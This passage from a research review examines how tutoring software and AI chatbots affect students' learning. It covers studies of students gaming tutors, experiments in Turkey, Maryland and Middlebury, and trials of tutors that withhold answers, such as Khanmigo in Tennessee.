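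Students were gaming only about 3 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of them did it while an observer was watching. Yet how often a student gamed had a correlation of −0.38 with the final test score, which made it about as good a predictor as the student's starting knowledge. Chatting and other time off task took up far more of the lesson but had a much weaker link with scores. Students who gamed often also scored lower than others who had started with the same knowledge, which makes it less likely that gaming is merely what weak students do. This doesn't show that gaming lowers scores, though, since students who dislike maths may both game more and learn less.

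Baker's group next tried to stop gaming by adding a cartoon puppy called Scooter, who looked unhappy when a student gamed and then set extra exercises on whatever the student had skipped. Students with Scooter gamed less. Those who received many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than frequent gamers normally do, perhaps because they ended up doing the work. Scooter reduced gaming partly by making it a waste of time, and it is hard to say whether the reduction would have lasted without him.

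### Teaching students to ask for help well

Ido Roll, Aleven, Bruce McLaren and Koedinger wanted to make a lasting change in how students asked for help. Their Help Tutor ran alongside an ordinary geometry tutor and gave students feedback on their requests for help, while the geometry tutor gave them feedback on the geometry.

The program needed a definition of good help-seeking that it could apply to each click, so the researchers wrote a set of rules. A student should take time to think about each step, then try it if it looks familiar and ask for a hint if it doesn't. After opening a hint, the student should read it and decide whether it is enough before asking for the next one. After an error that the student can't explain, a hint is better than another guess. The program compared every action with these rules, using its estimate of how well the student had mastered each skill, how long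 the student had waited and what the student had done before. It counted a quick guess on a barely practised skill as an error, as well as a request for the next hint that came too soon for anyone to have read the last one. The student then got a short message, such as advice to slow down.

When the researchers ran an early version of the rules on old logs, it classed nearly three-quarters of students' actions as errors. A tutor that flagged errors that often would have been unbearable, so they made the rules more lenient. Still, students who made more of these errors learned less geometry.

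In the first classroom study, with 58 students, those who used the Help Tutor made fewer help-seeking errors while it was running. The researchers found no evidence that these students had learned to seek help well, rather than just following the tutor's messages, or that they had learned more geometry.

For the second study, with 67 students, the researchers added lessons on when to ask for help and exercises in which students predicted whether they could solve a problem, tried it and compared the result with the prediction. Students again made fewer errors, and this time the improvement lasted. In the month after the researchers switched the support off, the students still asked for help better than the comparison group while working on new geometry topics. They were also better at describing good help-seeking. But on a paper test that offered hints, they used the hints no better than the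 comparison group, and they had learned no more geometry.

The students kept the habit after the reminders stopped, although perhaps only when using this software. Nobody tested whether they behaved differently with a textbook or a teacher. There are several possible reasons the habit didn't improve their geometry. Poor help-seeking may be a symptom of weak understanding or low interest rather than a cause of poor learning, in which case correcting it would do little for scores. The hints may also not have been good enough to be worth reading carefully.

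Or the study may have been too small. With 67 students in two groups, a difference in scores has to be roughly half a standard deviation (SD) to be distinguishable from chance, though good pre-test scores reduce that threshold somewhat. The big trials of whole courses found gains of 0.2 SD at best, and better use of hints alone is unlikely to do more. Detecting a gain of 0.1 SD would take about 3,000 students, roughly as many as took part in Maine.

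## What happens to learning when students use chatbots for homework?

The share of American middle-school, high-school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48 per cent in May 2025 to 62 per cent that December, according to a national RAND survey described in Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026). eSchool News reported the figures in *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026).

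Students use AI to look up facts, brainstorm, make sense of an assignment or get the finished answer, and they judge these uses differently. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, a summary for Californian school boards, reports that 45 per cent of students think getting direct answers is cheating, while 80 per cent think using AI to understand an assignment is not. Education Week (2026) reports that by December 68 per cent also thought AI harms critical thinking, though Schwartz notes in the article that students' worry isn't proof of harm.

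Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool *cognitive offloading*. Writing down a phone number and using a calculator are both examples. Offloading usually improves the immediate result, and it does little harm when the result is what matters. Homework is different because its purpose is practice. A teacher who assigns 3(x − 4) = 18 already knows that x is 10. A student who gets the answer from a chatbot misses some of that practice, but may get a clearer explanation than the textbook offers.

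### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam on the same material.

The researchers randomly divided students into three groups, which differed only in the help they had during practice. One group used textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which looked and behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had extra instructions to guide students without giving away the answer. Teachers had also supplied the solution to each problem, common mistakes and suitable hints.

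During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

Many students had asked GPT Base for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they used it as a crutch. GPT-4 solved these problems correctly only about half the time. GPT Tutor helped much more during practice, partly because it had the teachers' solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so a student who copies from one today would get better practice marks than the Turkish students did, but would probably learn no more.

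The students misjudged how much the chatbots had helped them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although they hadn't. This matters outside the experiment because students at home decide for themselves how to use a chatbot, and getting correct answers all evening feels like successful study.

The hints in GPT Tutor prevented the loss. Students who used it more than doubled their practice scores but showed no clear gain an hour later.

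### Homework that nobody supervises

The Turkish students had to stay in the room until the session ended. At home, a student can use any chatbot or none and stop at any time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effects of this freedom in ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. Its data cover 3.2 million attempts at practice problems from 2015 to 2025, but don't show whether a student had a chatbot open in another window.

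Rismanchian and colleagues compared students' work on word problems and graph problems, because chatbots can do the first kind much more easily. A word problem about mixing two solutions is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the ALEKS screen. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would prove little without this distinction, since the pandemic and changes to courses also affected students in those years. Weaker preparation or an easier course should affect both kinds of problem, but chatbots should mainly affect word problems.

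By autumn 2025, the time students spent on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems by 27 per cent in college, 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school. Fifth-graders, who probably have the least freedom to use a chatbot, showed no change.

Working faster could mean that students have become better at word problems, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Rismanchian and colleagues checked this with ALEKS placement exams, which colleges use to decide which maths course a new student should take. Students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised exams, by about 12 per cent relative to graph problems, but they didn't speed up at all in supervised ones.

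The supervised exams also gave some evidence on learning. Most questions on these exams depend on the student's earlier answers, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that the software assigns regardless of those answers. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent over about three years. A fall of that size would take a student from 80 per cent correct to 75 per cent. On unsupervised exams, the same comparison showed an 85 per cent rise in the odds.

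The figure of 3.2 million applies only to the time students spent. The evidence that they learned less comes from 6,698 answers and is consistent with the odds falling by anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Still, it is hard to think of anything besides chatbots that would make students faster and more accurate on word problems only when they are unsupervised.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, report a much larger loss. They combined 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in a Chinese county with a survey that asked when each student started using AI. They compared the scores of students before and after starting to use AI, and used students who never did as a comparison group. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 per cent higher, the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, and scores on closed-book monthly exams were 20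 per cent lower. The drop in exam scores was small in the first month and then grew, so a short experiment could miss most of it.

A 20 per cent drop in these exam averages is 1.4 SD, which would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues note that the effect is about half as large relative to the spread of scores in a single subject, which would still be enormous. Students also chose when to start using AI. A student who was losing interest in school might start outsourcing homework and do worse in exams for the same reason, and the whole drop would then be wrongly attributed to AI. By the end, about 80 per cent of students reported using AI, so the comparison group was an unusual minority.

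A randomized trial avoids that problem, and the University of Maryland ran one before offering its own AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the education researcher Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report results for 2,379 students in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course, and students' activity on the course website was 0.90 SD lower. The loss in grades seemed greater for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

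Across all the courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD. This estimate is less certain, because chance alone could produce a gap that large up to one time in ten. With only thirty professors, a few strict graders in one group could shift the result. Students may also have been less active on the website because they were asking the assistant their questions instead, which would have been harmless if their grades had held up.

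In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Barcaui let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT and asked the rest to avoid AI tools. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent of the questions right and the others got 68.5 per cent, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations.

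The ChatGPT group had spent an average of 3.2 hours preparing, and the others 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap in test scores by about 40 per cent but did not eliminate it. Only 85 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. The test also covered every topic in the study, although each student had prepared a talk on just one. Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT group forgot more quickly, but without a test at the end of the two weeks, we can't tell whether they forgot more or had learned less.

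### When chatbot users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the others could use the web and the library but not AI. Everyone then took a short test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

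Students who had been free to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later, and their second essays were 0.24 SD better. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more. The results a week later fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces that gain to 0.15 SD. The researchers found no rule-breaking in the second session, so cheating doesn't explain the later gain.

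The students who used AI in this study judged its effect more accurately than the Turkish students had. They thought it had raised their scores by 3 percentage points, and the real effect a week later was about 4. Students who hadn't been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised theirs by 25.

The Middlebury result is not the only exception. A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues describes an experiment by Anand and Idan (2026), in which American college students who used a general-purpose chatbot to learn unfamiliar material also did better on a later test without it. Those who were good at writing prompts, and at filtering and checking the replies, learned the most. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier experiments that gave students AI while they learned and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those experiments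 used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary ChatGPT, but it does show that trials don't usually find losses like the one in Turkey.

### Explanations or answers?

Differences in study time probably explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone 35 minutes and most students used all of it, so the chatbot couldn't shorten their studying. They warn that AI could reduce learning where students are free to spend the saved time on something else. In studies from Brazil and China, students who used AI finished sooner and learned less.

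Study time can't explain the loss in Turkey, because every group had the same session. The kind of work may matter there. A student who reads a good explanation of carbon capture learns much of what a test on it would cover, but a student who reads a solved equation gets no practice solving one.

The most popular explanation is that asking a chatbot for explanations helps learning and asking it for answers harms it. Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations and found that 61 per cent of the AI users had only worked with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things, while 9 per cent had only had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. A week later, without AI, they did slightly worse than those students, while students who had asked for explanations were still about 0.24 SD ahead on the test. In China,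 AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little in their exams, and the large losses were among the 81 per cent of users who finished suspiciously fast. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann and colleagues likewise found no overall effect in two laboratory experiments, but students who asked for explanations understood more than those who asked for solutions.

These are mostly exploratory comparisons, made after the fact, between students who chose how to use the tool. At Middlebury, 9 per cent of the AI users is only six or seven people. Students who ask for explanations may also be more interested in the subject, and might have learned more even without a chatbot.

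Researchers can get round this by steering a random group of students towards better use of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that did so, with methods such as written advice, required note-taking and a prompt that withholds answers. Later scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores, which casts some doubt on the idea that pasting was the problem. UMass Amherst reports a similar result from two sections of an economics course, with 57 students in total. The section that used AI with structured guidance was more engaged and confident than the section that couldn't use AI, but did no better in exams.

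Walker and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and concluded that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than students who use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. They think the type of use may explain the conflicting results, but that no one has established this. That seems right, because there is fairly strong evidence that copying answers teaches little, but much weaker evidence that asking for explanations teaches more than ordinary study.

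### Do people give up sooner after using a chatbot?

Most of these studies measured what students knew. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu, Christian and colleagues, a different team from the one in Maryland, also measured a habit, persistence. The team recruited American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

In the first experiment, everyone had 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group also had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, but there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a decision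 not to try.

The table gives the average results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

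Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that check with the AI's help, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took at the start without AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar showing solutions these people had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost the AI. The gap in problems solved then fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping fell to 3 points, which could easily be chance, but it was clear again in the reading experiment, which used practice questions for the SAT, a college admission test. The evidence that people did worse after losing the AI is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more.

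In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They skipped 13 per cent of the final problems and solved 65 per cent, while people who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5 per cent and solved 76 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well on the test at the start, so this seems to be more support for explanations over answers, but some of the poor results among people who asked for answers probably reflect their ability or determination before the experiment. The 12 per cent of the AI group who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent in the comparison group, who had also worked without AI. The most likely reason is that people who ignored the AI were better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and the three easy questions on the first test didn't detect this.

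Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Simpler explanations are also possible. People who had copied 11 or 12 answers had practised less, and may have skipped problems because they didn't know how to start. They had also just lost useful help, and had little reason to try because their pay didn't depend on their answers.

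Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours, because participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. Roll and colleagues taught students to ask for help well and found a month later that the improvement had lasted. Nobody in the chatbot experiments used the AI for more than 15 minutes, but many students now use a chatbot for homework throughout the school year.

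## Do students learn more when the tutor holds back the answer?

Teaching modes depend on the assumption that students learn more by working towards an answer than by reading one. In *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, Bailey (2026) argues that AI helps when it creates the conditions for *productive struggle*, in which working on a problem students haven't yet mastered leads to better learning later. Bailey's main example is a five-month trial with more than 700 high-school students, in which an algorithm chose each student's next practice problem. These students scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam than students who got their problems in a fixed order. But both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial is evidence for choosing problems well and didn't test whether withholding answers helps. The Turkish experiment tests this more directly, and it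 found that the hints in GPT Tutor prevented a loss in learning but didn't produce a clear gain.

### Why struggle might help

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for changes that make practice harder but learning more durable. Examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to recall a rule instead of rereading it. Students who practise this way often make more mistakes while practising but remember more weeks later. Bjork concludes that performance during practice is a poor guide to what students will remember. He also says a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Waiting for a student to recall the rule for brackets doesn't help if they never learned it.

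The learning scientist Manu Kapur goes further with *productive failure*, in which students tackle a problem before anyone has taught them how to solve it. In one lesson, students see how many goals three footballers scored each year over twenty years and must invent a way to measure who is most consistent. Hardly anyone invents the standard deviation, but they draw graphs, count the years close to the average or add up the year-to-year changes. The teacher then compares these attempts with the standard method. Other classes get the explanation first and practise afterwards. Both groups usually learn the calculation equally well, but the students who tried the problem first understand the idea better.

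In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies comparing students who tried a problem before getting the explanation with students who got the explanation first. Those who started with the problem did 0.36 standard deviations better on average, but among children in second to fifth grade the results favoured starting with the explanation.

### Why novices might need the answer

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued the opposite in a 2006 article on why minimal guidance fails. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A novice trying to solve an equation has to keep track of the goal, the current line and the possible next moves, which leaves little capacity for noticing the rule. Sweller calls this burden *cognitive load*. A *worked example*, a problem with its full solution set out step by step, removes the need to search for a method. In many experiments,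 novices who studied worked examples later solved similar problems better than novices who had spent the time solving problems themselves. The advantage shrinks as students learn more and can reverse, since reading familiar steps teaches them little.

A tutor's questions can add to a student's mental load. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) warn that a tutor that misjudges what a student knows may replace one question the student can't answer with several.

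In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven, who had found students clicking through hints to reach the answer, named the problem of how to balance giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*. Help saves time and prevents floundering, but it may leave the student with little to think about. Withholding it makes the student think, but takes longer and leads to more errors and frustration. A designer can't work out from these trade-offs alone how much help is best for a particular student on a particular problem.

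The theories conflict less than this suggests, because Kapur's students do get a full explanation. Three features of his lessons probably make the struggle productive. Students know enough to start, since they can all calculate an average. They can approach the task in several ways, so even a failed attempt gives the teacher an idea to discuss. And the explanation comes afterwards, when students can compare it with what they tried. By contrast, a student who doesn't know what brackets mean can only guess at how to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. A chatbot that gives one hint after another on such a problem also departs from productive failure, because it interrupts the struggle early and may never explain the idea.

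### An experiment that hints lost

In the trial by Cao and colleagues, students who got hints first scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower than students who got the answer and an explanation straight away. The hints-first group felt more independent but reported more mental effort, 6.84 versus 6.17 on a nine-point scale.

To find out why they did worse, Cao and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into the possible routes that produced it. For each route, they multiplied how much the hints changed a factor by how strongly that factor was related to the test score. For example, hints raised how encouraged students felt by 0.45 points, and each extra point went with 0.50 more marks on the test, so the estimated effect through encouragement is a gain of about 0.22 marks out of 20.

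| Route | Change due to hints | Marks per unit of change | Effect on test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling encouraged | +0.45 | +0.50 | +0.22 |
| Feeling independent | +0.35 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| Mental effort | +0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Tasks with three or more attempts | +0.57 | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Everything else | | | −0.90 |
| Total | | | −0.83 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that encouragement helped and that repeated attempts, which may have been guesses, did harm. But those two effects almost cancel out, so "everything else" accounts for the whole loss. Even the harm from repeated attempts is uncertain, because students who found a task hard would have needed more attempts and also scored lower, and the hints-first design itself added an extra round.

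A simpler explanation is that the hints-first students saw fewer explanations. Eight of the 13 tasks were multiple-choice, and if these students chose the right option at once, even by guessing, they got praise and some advice but weren't told why it was right. The other group got the explanation whether they were right or wrong. Both groups practised for about half an hour, and the test was about a principle that students could learn by reading, so the extra attempts may have used up time better spent on explanations.

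### An experiment that guiding questions won

Asher and colleagues got the opposite result with 400 American adults who couldn't set up a simple equation about fencing. Each person attempted three practice problems and received one of four kinds of reply. The most elaborate came from an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

In one problem, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing to enclose a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant removed a whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

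The table gives average results. The test followed immediately, without AI, and the scores are for harder versions of the practice problems.

| Reply after an attempt | Test score | Minutes of practice | Frustration (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Equation and standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| The same, plus an AI explanation of the person's own error | 42% | 7.3 | 3.1 |
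| Guiding questions from an AI tutor | 54% | 13.3 | 2.5 |

Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questions would not be worth the time, but people who got them scored 0.24 SD higher than the two explanation groups combined, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They did no better on a harder question that combined several skills. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took almost twice as long. But in a trial with 132 programming students, *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) found that students gave their lowest ratings to an assistant that asked guiding questions and had the full context of the task. It found no significant difference in how well students understood their work.

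The two experiments probably had different results partly because of what students did after a mistake. In Asher's experiment, only the people with the AI tutor could try the same problem again. In Cao's, both groups could, and the group that saw the answer did better. Perhaps a second try helps students learn, and withholding the answer is just one way to prompt it. Asher's tutor also broke each problem into smaller questions that people could usually answer. It led them to a correct equation after 64 per cent of their errors, then explained why the equation was right.

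The extra time could also explain the difference, since the people who got explanations might have caught up with six more minutes on new problems. Asher and colleagues expect guiding questions to still work better for learners with many gaps in their knowledge, but nobody has yet run that comparison.

### Making students wait

A simpler way to withhold help is to delay access to the chatbot. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* with 334 university students in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study an extract from an economics textbook, then took a multiple-choice test without help. One group had only the text, another could use an AI tutor throughout the study period, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading.

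Fischer and colleagues expected the delay to help. Compared with students who had only the text, those who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher, and the delayed group scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 SD, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

Students with free access read for nearly six minutes before asking their first question and asked more as they went on, apparently when they got stuck. The delayed students sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Yet students in all groups thought it would be best to read for at least 15 minutes first, and the delayed students were as confident in their results as those with free access. As with the Turkish students, their impressions didn't accurately reflect what they had learned.

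The delay in Berlin made students read but didn't make them attempt a problem. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) linked chatbot access to students' attempts. In the study, 105 students read three short texts on social media and self-image and answered questions on each. For some students, an algorithm that the researchers had trained on simulated students decided when to open the chatbot. The training rewarded the algorithm for opening the chatbot after failed attempts and penalized it for opening the chatbot too early. Other students had either constant access or none.

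On a later test without AI, students with timed access averaged 5.11 out of 8, which was better than the 4.03 of those with unlimited access but no better than the 5.25 of those with no chatbot. The timed group made only 2.5 requests per student on average, and 43 per cent of its students never used AI, while the unlimited group averaged 11 requests. The result therefore looks more like evidence for using less AI than for any particular timing. Rotter and colleagues also assigned conditions to nine whole sessions rather than to individual students, so a lively or tired group could account for some of the gap.

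Unlimited access helped Fischer's students in Berlin but apparently hurt Rotter's in Barcelona. Rotter's students had to get through questions before they could finish, and some of those with unlimited access asked the chatbot to summarise the texts, which nobody in the timed group did. Fischer's students only had to understand a chapter, so the tutor had no task to do for them.

Another design gives students access to the chatbot only after they have done some work. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 adults to write a short essay on the four-day week. For one group, the AI would write text only after the person's own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. For another, it became available after the same delays, whatever they had written. The first group was later faster at finding errors in AI-written passages, and about as accurate. This suggests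 that a person's own work matters more than the wait. However, Su and colleagues recruited the second group later instead of assigning people at random, and they measured how people judged text, not what they learned.

Another option is to raise the price of help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic puzzle experiment in which some people could ask an AI cheaply and others had to pay more. People asked more often when it was cheap. When they later worked without the AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This gap may exist because people who are worse at puzzles ask for help more often.

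Walker and colleagues also found inconsistent results in studies of when to provide AI support. They list Rotter's study and one by Singh and colleagues among those that found no immediate learning benefit over static materials or ordinary practice software.

### A trial in twenty middle schools

All these experiments tested students within the same session, when struggle is least likely to have helped. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) waited a week to test students. Their trial included more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, who spent one class period on a maths practice program called NUMI.

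The program randomly assigned each student to one of two topics. It also randomized whether the student had an AI tutor and whether they had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Students without the AI saw the full worked solution after every mistake. Students with it could ask for help with the first step, and the tutor would offer a choice between the correct step and a common misconception. After a first mistake, the tutor took them through the solution step by step, asking questions along the way. The trial therefore compared something close to a worked example with something close to guided struggle.

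Requiring students to get three answers right in a row before moving on led them to practice more, but it didn't help them learn more. Among students without AI, those under the rule attempted 4.6 more questions on the first exercise but got only 1.2 more right, and they were 29 percentage points more likely to reach three in a row. A week later, they did no better on the test than students who could move on freely. Some may have reached the target through luck or by getting used to very similar questions.

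Among students who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the next attempt after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. Students with the AI tutor also made fewer mistakes to begin with, so the two groups' mistakes may not be comparable.

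The test a week later had four questions, two on the topic the student had practised and two on the other topic. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2 per cent of those with the AI correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0 per cent of those without it. The two groups did essentially the same on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, so the AI group were not simply better at maths.

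A gain of three points is small, and chance could produce one that large about one time in fifteen. Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that the practice itself raised scores by only about four points on that exercise. The AI tutor made no clear difference to students who could move on freely. The researchers suggest that the rule gives students a reason to understand their mistakes and the tutor gives them a way to do it. That is plausible, but the evidence that the two work better together is imprecise, and the tutor took up time that students could have spent on later exercises.

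### Helping human tutors to hold back

Software can also influence how much a human tutor gives away. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a human tutor during a live session, and Rose Wang and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, tutors who had it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Their students were more likely to master maths topics, and students whose tutors had started with low ratings gained the most. The trial can't show that the questions caused the gains, because the suggestions may also have improved the tutors' explanations. A human tutor could also ignore a suggestion that didn't suit the student.

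### Which students and which tasks?

The evidence for withholding the answer is strongest when a student has tried a problem, knows part of the method and is stuck on one step. In the fencing experiment and the Tennessee trial, tutors then asked a smaller question, and students corrected their mistakes and later did slightly better on their own. Both studies involved procedures, which students need to practise. When the aim is to understand a principle or a chapter, an immediate explanation worked better in Cao's trial and probably in Fischer's.

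A student who knows too little to answer even the smaller questions is likely to need a worked example or a lesson on the missing rule. Asher and colleagues predict that neither questions nor explanations of the current problem would help such students much. A student who already understands has nothing to gain from more questions either. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervising an AI often had to step in because it kept asking questions after a student had the answer and wanted to move on.

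These conclusions apply mostly to small gains over short periods. Bjork and Kapur would expect the benefits of difficulty to appear later and on unfamiliar problems, but researchers have rarely tested students later or on such problems. None of these experiments tried Kapur's kind of lesson, in which a chatbot would let students work on an open problem alone and then compare their attempts with the standard method. Rotter and colleagues found no earlier study that had directly examined productive failure with generative AI.

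A tutor has to work out which kind of student it is dealing with, and the easiest way is to ask for an attempt first. A student who answers x + 2y = 500 has some idea of how fencing relates to the sides, while a student who leaves the reply blank might need to start with an example. The tutor then needs to notice when its questions aren't working. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier research on whether AI tutors that withhold answers change their help as a student stays stuck. Asher's tutor used a fixed limit of six replies. If the student still had no correct equation by then, the tutor gave the equation and explained it.

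## Will students use a tutor that makes them think?

In most of the experiments on withholding answers, students used the tutor for a single session with little else to do. During an ordinary school year, students can choose not to use it. *Take-up*, or how much students use a tool they have been given, is usually low for educational software.

Barshay describes what education researchers call the "5 percent problem". Software can help students who follow its recommended schedule, but usually only about one in twenty does. The others don't log in at home, or they do little during scheduled screen time. Because heavy users choose to use the software that much, their good results don't show what it would do for everyone else.

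### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in conditions that removed the usual obstacles to take-up. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, middle-school students who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy for two school years, with Khanmigo a click away. Khanmigo, which Khan Academy designed to coach, gave hints and asked questions but didn't supply answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software.

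Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, close to the amount its developer recommends. Over a school year they gained 0.06 SD more in maths than the comparison students. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second. The software cost about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring typically adds 0.2 to 0.4 SD but often costs several thousand dollars.

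No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so Oreopoulos and Low judged what the tutor added by comparing their results with an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI. That study estimated an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. In Tennessee, the gain was 0.0072. This is above the earlier average, even though weaker students usually gain less per hour, but it doesn't show that Khanmigo helped. The margin of error easily covers both earlier figures, and having an adult in the room might explain a difference of that size. Among the students who used Khan Academy, those who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with greater improvement once the researchers took mastered skills into account.

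### What students typed

Logs from the second year, covering 563 students and about 100,000 exercises, show that Khanmigo had little chance to help because most students didn't use it often. Although 96 per cent sent it at least one message, the median student sent one on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The table shows what the messages contained.

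| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke or an essay about pizza | 9.3% |

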